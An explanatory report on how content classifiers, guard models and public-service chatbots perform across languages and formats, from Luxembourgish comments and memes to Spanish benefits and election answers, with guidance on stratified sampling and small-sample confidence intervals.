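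The best model caught 20% of the 19,280 comments that moderators had held back, and would have let through the other 15,400 or so. Its decisions matched the moderators' on 78% of all comments, but a system that published everything would have matched them on 76%.

The task is difficult partly because moderators hold comments back for many reasons, including false claims about the news, and the words of a comment often don't show whether it is false. Many commenters also mix Luxembourgish with French or German. The best model, ByT5, reads text byte by byte, which may have helped it with mixed and irregular spelling. LuxemBERT, built for Luxembourgish, did worse than two multilingual models that were not designed to support the language. A specialist model is therefore not always the better choice, although it was for Tigrinya.

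To measure the effect of the age of the training data, the researchers trained two of the models on one year of comments at a time and tested every version on comments from 2022. Most models trained on comments from before 2015 did very badly. Models trained only on recent years, especially after 2019, did better than models trained on the whole period, although they had fewer training examples.

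The experiment can't separate changes in language from changes in moderation. By Ranasinghe and colleagues' own counts, the proportion of comments held back rose from 11.7% in 2012 to 23.9% in 2022, although they describe it as roughly the same each year. Moderators may have become stricter or commenters ruder. In either case, the labels from 2012 were a poor guide to what RTL's moderators would decide ten years later, so a platform should retest its classifier on recent decisions.

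To apply a separate threshold for each language, a platform must first identify the language of each post, which is harder when the post is short. The study's language-identification software was about 96% accurate on non-Luxembourgish comments longer than 200 characters, but only 64% accurate on short ones. A short French comment could therefore be judged by the threshold for Luxembourgish.

### Safety classifiers around language models

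Companies that offer chatbots use a similar classifier, often called a guard model, to check the user's message before the chatbot receives it, or the chatbot's answer before the user sees it. Most recent multilingual tests come from companies and researchers presenting their own guard, so the rankings deserve some caution, but the tests are still useful for showing how guards fail.

*SingGuard* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma-9B, a guard model from Google, had 87.7% accuracy and 95.2% precision but only 32.0% recall on chatbot answers from PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual test. It rarely flagged harmless answers, but it missed about two thirds of the harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) attributes such failures partly to training that never covered the boundary between safe and unsafe text in other languages. Its developers therefore measure missed harm and false alarms separately in each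 language.

Other guards are much more consistent across widely used languages. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, in its strict setting, had F1 scores between 85.7 and 89.8 on user messages in different languages, while ShieldGemma scored between 40.5 and 56.6. On another test, of toxic prompts collected in multiple languages, ShieldGemma's scores ranged from 40.8 in its worst language to 84.1 in its best. In a comparison in *Exstill* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored roughly 30 points lower on non-English messages than on English ones.

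#### Ten African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test on low-resource languages. The team started with questions that health workers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules for a chatbot. Other models then wrote one conversation in which the chatbot followed the rules and one in which it broke them. The team translated the material into ten languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Zulu, and asked eight guard models and seven general-purpose language models to tell the two kinds of conversation apart.

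The table shows F1 scores for seven of the models. In the middle column, the conversation was in an African language but the policy stayed in English.

| Model | Type | All in English | English policy, African conversation | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Guard | 50.22 | 44.50 | 37.61 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | Guard | 58.31 | 60.53 | 60.90 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | Guard | 86.76 | 69.91 | 67.00 |
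| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | Guard | 97.26 | 84.85 | 78.27 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | Guard | 95.11 | 81.48 | 51.96 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | General | 98.51 | 87.62 | 76.50 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (671B) | General | 98.42 | 83.14 | 80.59 |

A high score in English did not guarantee a high score in other languages. The 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 95.11 in English but 51.96 when everything was in an African language, which was lower than the smaller version's score. For 11 of the 15 models, leaving the policy in English gave better results than translating it. An operator who writes moderation rules in English can therefore reasonably start with those, then test a translated version.

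Llama Guard's low scores are partly a result of the test. The model classifies text using its own fixed categories of harm and cannot apply an operator's policy, so it did badly even in English. PolyGuard and CultureGuard also use fixed categories.

Translation errors in the test may also explain part of the drop outside English. The team used Google Translate, and native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages. The team discarded translations that an automated check scored at 70% or lower, which left 435 test examples in Swahili but only 39 in Nyanja, a language of Malawi. Across selected models, the error rate was 24% in Swahili and 44% in Nyanja, one of the highest, though the Nyanja figure is very rough because it is based on so few examples.

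#### Translated tests and local speech

PolyGuardPrompts also consists of translated English data, which leaves out insults and risks that exist only locally. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) criticizes earlier tests for this and uses examples that native speakers wrote or checked in seven Southeast Asian languages.

Moderation tools can also fail on local varieties of English. *Lost in Localization* (2025) tested commercial moderation services on Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore that borrows from Malay, Tamil and several Chinese languages. Amazon's service had an F1 of 71.2 for hateful content and 29.8 for insults. A language filter would probably label most of those posts as English, so a platform that reports accuracy only by language would include them in its English figure.

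Even scores on the same test may not be comparable. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) compares two sets of published results for PolyGuardPrompts that used slightly different procedures. For four of the five guards in both sets, the two scores are within two points of each other, but ShieldGemma-9B scored 31.8 in one and 46.8 in the other. A buyer who compared its score from one set with a rival's score from the other could badly misjudge the difference between them.

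*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the safeguards trained into chatbots also tend to be slightly weaker in languages other than English. However, *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) found no such gap for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

### Why memes defeat separate classifiers

Many posts on social media are memes, which usually put a short caption on a picture. A platform can extract the caption with OCR and send it to a text classifier, and send the picture to an image classifier. This catches memes whose caption or picture breaks a rule by itself, but misses those that are harmful only because of how the two combine.

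An invented meme puts the caption "The refugees have moved in next door" on a photograph of rats. The text classifier receives an ordinary sentence about neighbours, and the image classifier receives a picture that could come from a pest-control advertisement. Both give low scores, although the meme compares refugees to vermin. Lowering both thresholds far enough to catch it would also remove news about refugees and advertisements for rat traps. The same caption would be harmless on a photograph of a family carrying boxes.

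Facebook built its Hateful Memes Challenge around memes whose meaning depends on both the image and the caption. The dataset includes "benign confounders", which are harmless memes that closely resemble hateful ones, for instance with the same caption on a different picture. A model that uses only the caption would give both memes the same label and get one wrong. *Decoding Digital Discourse Through Multimodal Text and Image Machine Learning Models* (Nguyen, Yue and colleagues, 2025) cites an accuracy on the challenge of 84.7% for people and 64.73% for leading models, which are now several years old.

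#### Text, images or both

Nguyen and colleagues compared five models for detecting hateful posts in a study published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. They collected posts with memes from Facebook, Instagram and Twitter that mentioned race or LGBTQIA+ communities. Annotators labelled 13,000 posts, of which 8,521 met the study's criteria. The researchers trained one model on text only, one on images only and three on both. They then tried to improve the last three by adding synthetic examples of the rarer labels and information about each post's topic. The table shows each model's average F1 for detecting hateful posts.

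| Model | Input | First test | With added examples and topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Text | 0.65 | Not tested |
| VGG-16 | Image | 0.61 | Not tested |
| ResNet with fastText | Both | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| VisualBERT | Both | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| CLIP | Both | 0.59 | 0.73 |

In the first test, none of the combined models beat BERT, which received only text. That text included both the post and the caption that OCR software had extracted from the meme, so BERT had all the words. In many of these posts, the words alone may have been enough to identify the hate, even if the pictures were also relevant.

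The higher scores in the second set aren't good evidence that combined models are better, because the researchers didn't give BERT the same help, and it might have improved just as much. The two sets may also not measure the same thing. For negative sentiment, another label in the study, the improved VisualBERT has an average recall of 31% and an accuracy of 82%. That combination is impossible if the model was choosing between two labels, as the separate results for each sentiment suggest, because accuracy could not exceed 62% with that recall. Some of the later figures may describe only one of the two labels.

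The study also provides little evidence about languages other than English or the most disturbing images, because most posts were in English and the researchers filtered out nudity and violence before the annotators saw the posts. They removed emojis from the text as well, which would have hidden some sarcasm.

#### Testing a current model on memes

Current vision-language models are much larger than any of the five in the study and process words and pictures together. They can therefore connect the refugees in the caption with the rats in the photograph, but they may not always do so. Models in *TokenSwap* were weaker on pictures of objects than on pictures of words, and a meme often depends on recognizing an object and knowing what it implies.

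Operators can test for this by taking 50 memes that moderators have removed and making two harmless versions of each, one with a new picture and one with a new caption. If a model also flags the version with a new picture, it is probably reacting to the caption alone, such as the word "refugees". If it flags the version with a new caption, it is probably reacting to the picture alone, such as the rats. A model that flags none of the three has missed the connection between picture and caption. For a platform with users in many languages, native speakers should write some of the captions, since a translated joke may no longer be offensive or make sense.

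### What platforms must publish in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small businesses, to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year. If a platform uses automated moderation, the report must explain what the system is for, give indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error, and describe any safeguards. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break the accuracy indicators down by the official languages of the member states.

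This breakdown could show a gap like the one in the Maltese example, but only if the platform chooses a suitable indicator, since the Act doesn't prescribe a formula for accuracy. The European Commission has introduced common templates for data collected from July 2025. These make the reports easier to compare, but two platforms can still fill in the same template with figures from different kinds of sample.

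At the threshold of 0.8, the classifier in the example removed 103 English posts, of which 85 were harmful, and 49 Maltese posts, of which 40 were harmful. The platform could calculate at least three indicators from these results.

| Indicator | English | Maltese |
|---|---|---|
| Share of removals that were correct | 82.5% | 81.6% |
| Share of harmful posts removed | 85.0% | 40.0% |
| Share of removals reversed after an appeal | 8.7% | 6.1% |

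The first indicator makes the two languages look almost equal. A platform can calculate it by rechecking the posts it removed, but this check would miss the 60 harmful Maltese posts it left up. To estimate the second, the platform needs moderators who read Maltese to label a sample of all posts, including those the classifier did not flag.

The third depends on how many people appeal. The table assumes that users successfully appealed 9 of the 18 wrongly removed English posts, but only 3 of the 9 in Maltese. The classifier then appears to make fewer mistakes in Maltese, although the true share of wrongful removals is slightly higher. People may appeal less often if the form is hard to find or isn't in their language.

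Platforms also differ in their rules and in what they remove. A platform whose classifier mostly deletes spam can report higher accuracy than one that uses its classifier for hate speech, because spam is usually easier to recognize. Some posts don't fit the breakdown by language, such as memes without captions and comments that mix French and Luxembourgish. Tigrinya and Arabic are not official languages of any member state, so a platform can meet the requirement without publishing a figure for either.

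## Answering the public's questions in their own language

A chatbot that answers questions in Spanish can fail in more ways than a classifier that labels Spanish comments, because it has to find the right facts and write them out rather than just pick a label. The person asking can rarely tell when it has failed. The chatbot may understand the question but find only English documents, reply in English, translate an official term word for word, or write fluent Spanish that leaves out something the English answer would include.

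### One question about food benefits

In an invented example, a state agency sends a woman a letter in English ending her food benefits. She asks the agency's chatbot, "Me quitaron las estampillas. ¿Cuánto tiempo tengo para apelar?" (They took away my stamps. How long do I have to appeal?) According to the agency's English website, she has 90 days from the date of the letter to request a "fair hearing", and if she does so within 10 days, she keeps her benefits until the agency decides.

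The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches the agency's documents for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer based on them.

#### Finding the right page

The simplest search software matches words in the question to words in the documents, so "estampillas" matches nothing on an English page. Translating the question into English first produces "stamps", but the page may use only the program's official name. English speakers have this problem too. *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (2026) tested word-matching search on public benefits. The search looked reliable on questions in the agency's wording but failed on the plain-language questions that people type. The two kinds of question differed 5.9-fold in how much vocabulary they shared with the documents. Automatically adding related terms to each question fixed part of the problem, so the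 agency could add the program's official name whenever someone types "estampillas".

Other search software compares meanings, so it can match a Spanish question to an English page. But *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025) found that such software was strongly biased toward documents in widely used languages and in the language of the question. If the agency's only Spanish document about appeals is an old leaflet, the software may rank it above the current English page.

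#### Writing the answer

A model can find the right English page and still answer a Spanish question badly. *MLAIRE* (2026) gave models non-English questions with an English passage containing the answer, then with an equivalent passage in the question's language. With the English passage, the models were much less accurate and much less likely to reply in the user's language. This is a good reason to translate the most important pages in advance.

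The agency then has to keep both versions up to date, because the model may receive both. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found that models were generally worse at citing the relevant document when it was not in English but the irrelevant ones were.

Translating the question into English first has mixed results. *MATRI* (2026) tested this in a maternal health assistant. Compared with leaving the question untranslated, translation produced answers that stuck more closely to the retrieved documents and matched the user's language slightly better, but were slightly less correct and complete.

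Translating an official term literally can make a form harder to find, for example if a model writes "audiencia justa" for a fair hearing when the agency's Spanish form says "audiencia imparcial". A project in New Jersey produced a Spanish glossary of unemployment insurance terms and a set of prompts for translating them. Route Fifty's *How one state is expanding language access for UI applications* (2024) reports that Illinois was using the glossary for its own website. An operator can put the relevant glossary entries in the prompt.

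#### Checking it

Suppose a chatbot tells a benefits recipient, in good Spanish, that she has 90 days to request a hearing. The answer is true, in the right language and based on the right page, so it would pass most automatic checks. But it doesn't warn her that if she waits three weeks, her benefits will stop in the meantime.

To catch this error, the operator needs a list of what a complete answer must contain: the 90 days, the 10 days, the official term and how to make the request. Someone then has to check the English and Spanish answers against the list. Comparing the answers only with each other would miss the error if both left out the 10 days.

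### Election questions in English and Spanish

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization, used such lists in a large audit of models' answers about elections. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models 20 questions about each of ten US states, once in English and once in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voters' questions, such as whether they could vote by mail. The researchers compiled a full answer to each of these from official sources. A language model flagged possible gaps in the six models' answers, and seven analysts then judged them.

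| Ordinary questions | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete, all six models | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or wrong, all six models | 12% | 18% |
| Accurate and complete, GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Accurate and complete, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Accurate and complete, Meta's Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

Omissions accounted for about 64% of the drop in complete answers. Spanish answers more often left out a deadline or the fact that a voter without the required identification could cast a provisional ballot. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, so an operator can't find the omissions by measuring length. Literal translation also caused errors, such as confusing voting locations with county election offices.

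Answers that cited no sources were especially poor. Only a third of them were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. The researchers think the model probably hadn't searched the web in these cases. An agency can reduce this risk by making its chatbot search the agency's documents before every answer.

The other five questions for each state were leading ones based on false or misleading claims. The models refuted these claims almost as often in Spanish (89% of answers) as in English (91%). A language model graded the answers, and analysts checked 5% of its grades. Journalists and fact-checkers have written a lot about many of these claims, so the result may not apply to a new local rumour.

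De la Fuente and colleagues collected only one answer per model for each question in each language, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better than another. They chose states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so errors are more likely than in a typical state.

Their results also show how the wording of test questions can hide an omission. Utah asks people who vote by mail for four digits of an identification number, but a ballot without them can still count if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature. Only 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail did. An agency that tests its chatbot only with precise questions could get a misleadingly good result.

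#### The 2024 test

Before the 2024 presidential election, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news organization Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, ran a smaller test with the fact-checking group Factchequeado. They asked five models 25 questions in both English and Spanish. At least two fact-checkers rated each of the 250 answers, and a third broke ties. According to Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*, 52% of Spanish answers and 43% of English answers contained inaccuracies, though the article's summary box gives 50% and 40%.

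ISD's error rates are much lower than those in the 2024 test, but comparing the two can't show how much models have improved. The 2024 team counted a broken link as an inaccuracy, asked only about voting in Arizona and national politics, and mixed ordinary questions with common false claims. All five models it tested are now obsolete.

### Answers that apply the wrong country's rules

Some of the Spanish answers in 2024 were about the wrong country. Arizona has "federal only" voters, who have not provided adequate proof of citizenship and can vote only in federal elections. When the team asked about these voters in Spanish, Meta's Llama 3 described voting in Mexico.

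Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, measured this kind of error in English and Chinese. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. They gave the prompts to seven US and Chinese models under three sets of instructions, producing 2,520 answers. One bilingual annotator recorded which country each answer assumed. A second annotator checked 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 83%.

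When the instructions required a single answer, 74.5% of answers to English prompts assumed US rules and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts assumed China's. The prompt's language shifted the answers in the same direction in all seven models, including the American ones. A Chinese speaker in Ohio who asks about unemployment benefits could therefore get a fluent description of the wrong system.

The prompts were deliberately vague, so the percentages don't estimate how often this happens to real users. A state agency could address the problem by instructing the model to assume that every question concerns that state unless the user says otherwise. Wang and Suresh didn't test this. They recommend that general chatbots ask where the user is or state at the start which country the answer covers.

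Immigrants are especially exposed to this error. Matched-language audits of immigration questions are hard to find, so an agency that gives immigration advice will have to run its own.

### Health questions

Six tests of health answers gave different results on how much language matters, largely because they used different kinds of question. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used yes-or-no questions, such as whether cranberries can prevent urinary tract infections. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) used specialist exam questions. *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources* (Bashah, Quan and colleagues, 2026) used several formats to ask about emergencies at the dentist's.

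In the other three papers, experts judged whole answers. For *Lost in Translation?* (Suvarnakar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), 12 bilingual gastroenterologists rated answers about digestive illness. *Asymmetry between warmth and clinical substance in multilingual consumer health AI* took questions from patient forums and had two physicians judge the answers in each of six languages. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* checked answers for people with diabetes against clinical guidelines.

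| Test | Systems | Questions | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* | GPT-6 Sol | 172 exam questions | 99.4% correct | Spanish 99.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | 11 chatbots, May 2025 | 150 yes-or-no | 95.3% correct | Chinese 93.8% |
| Bashah and colleagues | 5 free chatbots, March 2026 | 130 in four formats | 93.5% correct | Arabic and Chinese combined 92.7% |
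| *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* | 3 chatbots | 46 answers per chatbot in each language | 8.0% harmful or against guidelines | Arabic 13.8% |
| *Asymmetry between warmth and clinical substance in multilingual consumer health AI* | 4 chatbots | 21 from patients | 3.6% of ratings "catastrophic" | Up to 15.5%, in Hebrew and Thai |
| Suvarnakar and colleagues | ChatGPT with GPT-4o, January 2025 | 14 from patients | 73.3% of ratings "accurate" | Spanish 39.9% |

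A yes-or-no answer can't leave out a deadline or a warning, so the small gaps in the first rows don't show that longer answers are equally complete in both languages. The evidence for large gaps has weaknesses too. The Arabic difference in the Ramadan test was not statistically significant. In the test with six languages, a different pair of physicians graded each language, so a strict pair would make the chatbots look worse in that language.

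The 39.9% accuracy that Suvarnakar and colleagues report for Spanish deserves the most caution. It is based on 14 answers, and it looks too low. The paper counts any score above 5 out of 10 as accurate and gives the median Spanish score as 6. If that is the median of all the ratings, at least half of them were accurate.

The six-language test is still useful for its description of the errors. The physicians checked 120 answers for particular key facts and found omissions, but no answer was confidently wrong about those facts. None of the 24 answers about a stroke made clear how urgent treatment was. These answers came from four chatbots in six languages, so they must include the English ones. Only 34.5% of the non-English answers that needed a local emergency number gave the right one. Dangerous answers sounded as warm as the others, so a user could not judge them by tone.

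### Tests of a model and tests of a service

ISD tested five of its six models through developers' programming interfaces, with web search turned on, and the sixth, Meta's, through its chatbot. Voters use apps, which may add their own instructions, filters and election safeguards. A Meta spokesperson made a similar point about the 2024 test, describing Llama 3 as an ingredient that the public shouldn't use directly.

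The added layers can also differ by language. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) tested Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages around the 2024 European and US elections. Microsoft's Copilot had a separate layer that blocked election questions. The chatbots' refusals were highly inconsistent across languages, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

The closest evidence for government services comes from Rutgers University, whose New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) audited 56 state and territory websites for SNAP, the main US food benefits program. The university's Bloustein School reports in *Advancing Language Equity in Chatbot Design for NJ’s Public Services* that some states' chatbots were easy to find but struggled with complicated eligibility questions and performed inconsistently in Spanish. These findings describe the chatbots that applicants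 use, but give less detail about the errors than ISD's audit.

Some failures are unrelated to the model's knowledge. Fortune (2026) reported that for months, people who called Washington State's Department of Licensing and chose Spanish heard an AI voice speaking English with a strong Spanish accent. The agency apologized and said it had fixed the problem, which one test call by a Spanish speaker would have revealed.

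An operator can test the whole service before launch by having bilingual people use it. *Multilingual Evaluation of a Large Language Model-Based Primary Care Chatbot* recruited 31 speakers of Mandarin, Spanish or Hindi to play patients talking to a clinic's chatbot. For the benefits service, testers would use the public website on an ordinary phone and click every link, since a correct Spanish answer may link to an English form.

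#### Questions about a photographed letter

The woman whose benefits have ended might upload a photograph of her letter and ask, in Spanish, what it means. The chatbot has to read the English text in the photograph, find the relevant rule and answer in Spanish. The election and health audits used typed questions, so they don't measure how often chatbots get this task wrong.

A misread date is particularly dangerous because the answer depends on it. The chatbot should repeat the date and type of letter in Spanish and ask her to confirm them before it works out a deadline. To find where errors arise, testers can ask about each letter in English and in Spanish, once with a photograph and once with typed text. If only the photographs cause errors, the chatbot needs better image reading. If Spanish questions get worse answers than English ones even when the letter is typed, the problem is in retrieval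 or writing.

### Deciding which languages to offer

A developer's list of supported languages is a poor basis for this decision. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) distinguishes the languages a model claims to support, those it can write in, and those in which it performs tasks reliably, and points out that the three can differ sharply. An agency needs evidence that the model reliably answers the questions the agency's own users ask. It can also decide differently for different questions in the same language.

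#### Offering the language fully

With full support, people can ask anything and follow up when they don't understand. ISD's results make this plausible for Spanish with a strong model, since GPT-5.5's share of complete answers was only 7 percentage points lower than in English. But 18% of its Spanish answers were still incomplete, outdated or wrong, and results will probably be weaker in languages with less training text.

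De la Fuente and colleagues argue that the language gap is unlikely to close by itself as models improve, because it comes mostly from omissions. Their figures are mixed. The best model in English had the smallest gap, but Gemini 3.5 Flash, the second best, lost more than 20 points in Spanish. A reasonable rule is to offer full support in a language only when answers in it meet the same standard of completeness as the English ones.

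#### Offering checked answers only

Staff can write full answers to the most common questions, have a qualified translator check each translation, and let the chatbot choose among the answers without rewriting them. The woman asking about her appeal would get both deadlines and the correct name of the hearing. The chatbot may still choose the wrong answer, so it should show the question each answer addresses.

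Machine translation can reduce the cost. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet translate 100 sets of instructions into Spanish, and Spanish-speaking physicians and interpreters judged the translations accurate. This supports using a model for first drafts in Spanish, but it isn't evidence for doing so in Tigrinya. The main drawbacks of prepared answers are that many questions won't have one and that staff must update every translation when a rule changes.

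#### Handing over to a person

A caseworker or interpreter can ask what the letter says, look up the woman's case and notice that her 10 days end tomorrow. Handing over to a person is the best choice for appeals, emergencies and anything that depends on someone's own file, but it costs more and may mean a long wait, particularly outside office hours. The chatbot should pass on the conversation and her language so she doesn't have to repeat herself, and it should still give her any checked deadline before she joins the queue.

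#### Saying that the language is unsupported

If an agency has no reliable answers and no interpreter in a person's language, the chatbot should say that it can't help in that language. She can then look for help elsewhere, whereas a confident wrong answer may cause her to lose an appeal. A translator should write the message in her language in advance and include a phone number and the address of an office or community group.

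Refusing to answer has a downside, however, because many people have no better source. About 27.7 million people in the United States reported limited English in 2023, and more than half were citizens, according to the Migration Policy Institute. The California Health Care Foundation (CHCF, 2026) links language barriers to more hospital readmissions and a higher risk of medical errors. Digital Government Hub's *AI Translation Assistants for Unemployment Insurance Benefits* (2024) reports that a worker from Colombia told the makers of a New Jersey translation toolkit that being run over by a train would be better than filling in a US form.

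People whom an agency turns away may ask a general chatbot instead. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that about 39% of the conversations it studied were in languages other than English, and suggests that some people use ChatGPT to deal with institutions that work mainly in English. An agency should therefore compare a limited service with what people would otherwise use. Ten checked answers in Vietnamese may be much better than an unchecked answer from a chatbot that doesn't know which state the user lives in, but they would be a poor replacement for a Vietnamese-speaking caseworker who answers the phone within five minutes.

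US agencies also need legal advice before refusing to answer questions in a particular language. The Migration Policy Institute's *State and Local Language Access Efforts Amid Federal Policy Shifts* notes that longstanding civil rights requirements still apply despite the 2025 change in federal policy.

The invented benefits agency has a strong model, two Spanish-speaking caseworkers and a contract for telephone interpreters. It might divide the work as follows.

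| Language | General questions | Deadlines and appeals | Questions about a person's own case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Chatbot answers freely, after passing the same test as in English | Checked answers, with an offer to speak to a caseworker | Spanish-speaking caseworker |
| Vietnamese | Checked answers only | Checked answers, with an offer of an interpreter | Interpreter by phone |
| Tigrinya | Prepared message that the chatbot can't answer in Tigrinya, with a phone number | Interpreter by phone | Interpreter by phone |

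## Measuring errors on rare kinds of input

Because rare inputs barely affect overall accuracy, an operator has to test each kind of input separately, with enough examples of each.

### How 94.4% accuracy can hide failures

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments and a classifier labels all of them. The table shows what somebody who checked every label would find.

| Kind of comment | Number | Accuracy | Wrong labels |
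|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 9,750 | 95% | About 488 |
| Spanish text | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| Image-only | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| **All** | **10,000** | **94.4%** | **About 558** |

If the classifier got all 50 image-only comments wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 94.2%. If it handled Spanish and images as well as English text, its overall accuracy would be 95.0%. Readers could not distinguish these systems by overall accuracy alone.

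In practice, the team wouldn't check all 10,000 labels. It might check a random sample of 200, which would contain four Spanish comments and one image-only comment on average. Each draw has a 99.5% chance of missing the image-only comments, so the chance of drawing none is about 37% (0.995^200). There is roughly another 37% chance of drawing exactly one, in which case the measured accuracy on image-only comments would be either 0% or 100%.

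Four Spanish comments are still too few to judge the classifier. If it is right on 80% of Spanish comments, it has a 41% chance of getting all four right, and the team might then conclude that the classifier has no trouble with Spanish. A larger random sample would help, but to get 50 Spanish comments on average, the team would have to label 2,500 comments, more than 2,400 of them in English.

### Sampling each kind separately

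In stratified sampling, the team divides the comments into groups and draws a random sample from each one. It could use the same 200 labels to check 100 English comments, 50 Spanish comments and all 50 image-only comments. The team can take the groups and their sizes from the inventory of inputs.

If the classifier performs as in the table, it will be right on about 95, 40 and 20 of these, or 155 out of 200. That is 77.5%, far below its overall accuracy, because the rare kinds make up half of the sample but only 2.5% of the comments. To recover the overall figure, the team multiplies each group's accuracy by the group's share of all comments and adds the results:

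(0.975 × 95%) + (0.020 × 80%) + (0.005 × 40%) = 94.4%

This is called reweighting. The team now has the overall accuracy as well as a usable figure for each group. The overall figure is less precise than the one from the random sample, with a margin of error of about 4.2 percentage points instead of 3.2, because only 100 of the labels are for English comments. An agency that needs more precision could label 200 English comments and the same 100 others.

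Reweighting also depends on an accurate inventory. A labeller who finds a Spanish attachment among the English comments should record it, because there are probably more.

### Confidence intervals for small groups

An accuracy of 80% on 50 comments is an estimate, and another 50 comments would probably give a different one. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If a team drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

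| Kind of comment | Right | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 95 of 100 | 95% | 88.8–97.8% |
| Spanish text | 40 of 50 | 80% | 67.0–88.8% |
| Image-only | 20 of 50 | 40% | 27.6–53.8% |

The image-only sample contains every image-only comment the agency received, so the 40% figure has no sampling error for this consultation. The interval applies to the next consultation, if people send similar images.

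These intervals use Wilson's formula, which works for small samples. The formula in most introductory textbooks relies on the central limit theorem, which requires a large sample. If a classifier gets three of four Spanish comments right, the textbook formula gives an interval from 33% to 117%. If it gets all four right, the interval has no width, which would mean the classifier is certain to be 100% accurate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples. Bootstrap intervals, which repeatedly resample the test data, also performed poorly in its comparison. The central limit theorem also doesn't apply to F1, because F1 isn't a simple average.

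#### How many error-free cases are enough

Suppose a team wants to claim that a classifier is wrong on fewer than 5% of Spanish comments, and it finds no errors in its sample. If the true error rate were exactly 5%, each comment would have a 95% chance of being right, and the chance of *n* right answers in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. To make the claim with 95% confidence, the team needs a sample so large that this chance is below 5%:

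0.95ⁿ < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4

The team therefore needs 59 comments. By the same reasoning, if a sample of *n* comments contains no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Cases without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even with a perfect score on 18 comments, the size of Imbue's gold set, the true error rate could still be as high as about 15%. When there are no errors in a sample of 18 or more cases, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

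One error raises the requirement from 59 cases to 93, and two raise it to 124. Good systems will often fail the 59-case test, since a classifier with a true error rate of 1% has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake. The team should choose the sample size and the number of errors it will allow before it starts. If it keeps adding comments until the result looks good, it can no longer claim 95% confidence.

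The calculation also requires independent cases drawn at random from the group. Fifty-nine copies of one campaign letter provide little more information than a single copy. Asking 15 questions about each of 18 comments doesn't produce 270 independent cases either, because one hard-to-read comment may cause several wrong answers.

### Reporting the worst group

An operator who measures accuracy for each group can report the lowest figure, which machine learning researchers call worst-group accuracy, alongside the average. A well-known task that uses this measure is CivilComments in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for models whose input differs from their training data.

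The task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. The dataset has 450,000 comments, and several crowdworkers labelled each one for toxicity and for any mention of demographic identities, such as a religion or a gender. Splitting the comments that mention each of eight identities into toxic and non-toxic gives 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. A model's score is its lowest accuracy on any group.

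The division into toxic and non-toxic matters because a model can be equally accurate on comments about two identities but make different errors on each. It might wrongly flag harmless comments that mention one religion and miss toxic comments that mention another. A comment classifier can have the same problem if, for example, it misses most of the Spanish commenters who report damp but correctly classifies nearly everyone who doesn't.

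Researchers have since used the task to compare training methods. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) found that standard training, which minimizes the average error, produced the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy of the methods it compared. The paper's own method, Fish, beat the best earlier method by 4% on worst-group accuracy in the test data, and its average accuracy was close to that of standard training. An operator who picks the model with the best average may therefore pick the one that does worst on some group. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) also reports results on the same 16 groups.

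CivilComments can't show how well a model handles Spanish or photographs, because it groups comments by whom they mention. An operator can use the same score but has to define groups that fit the inputs they receive. The score also can't reveal a problem in a group that nobody defined.

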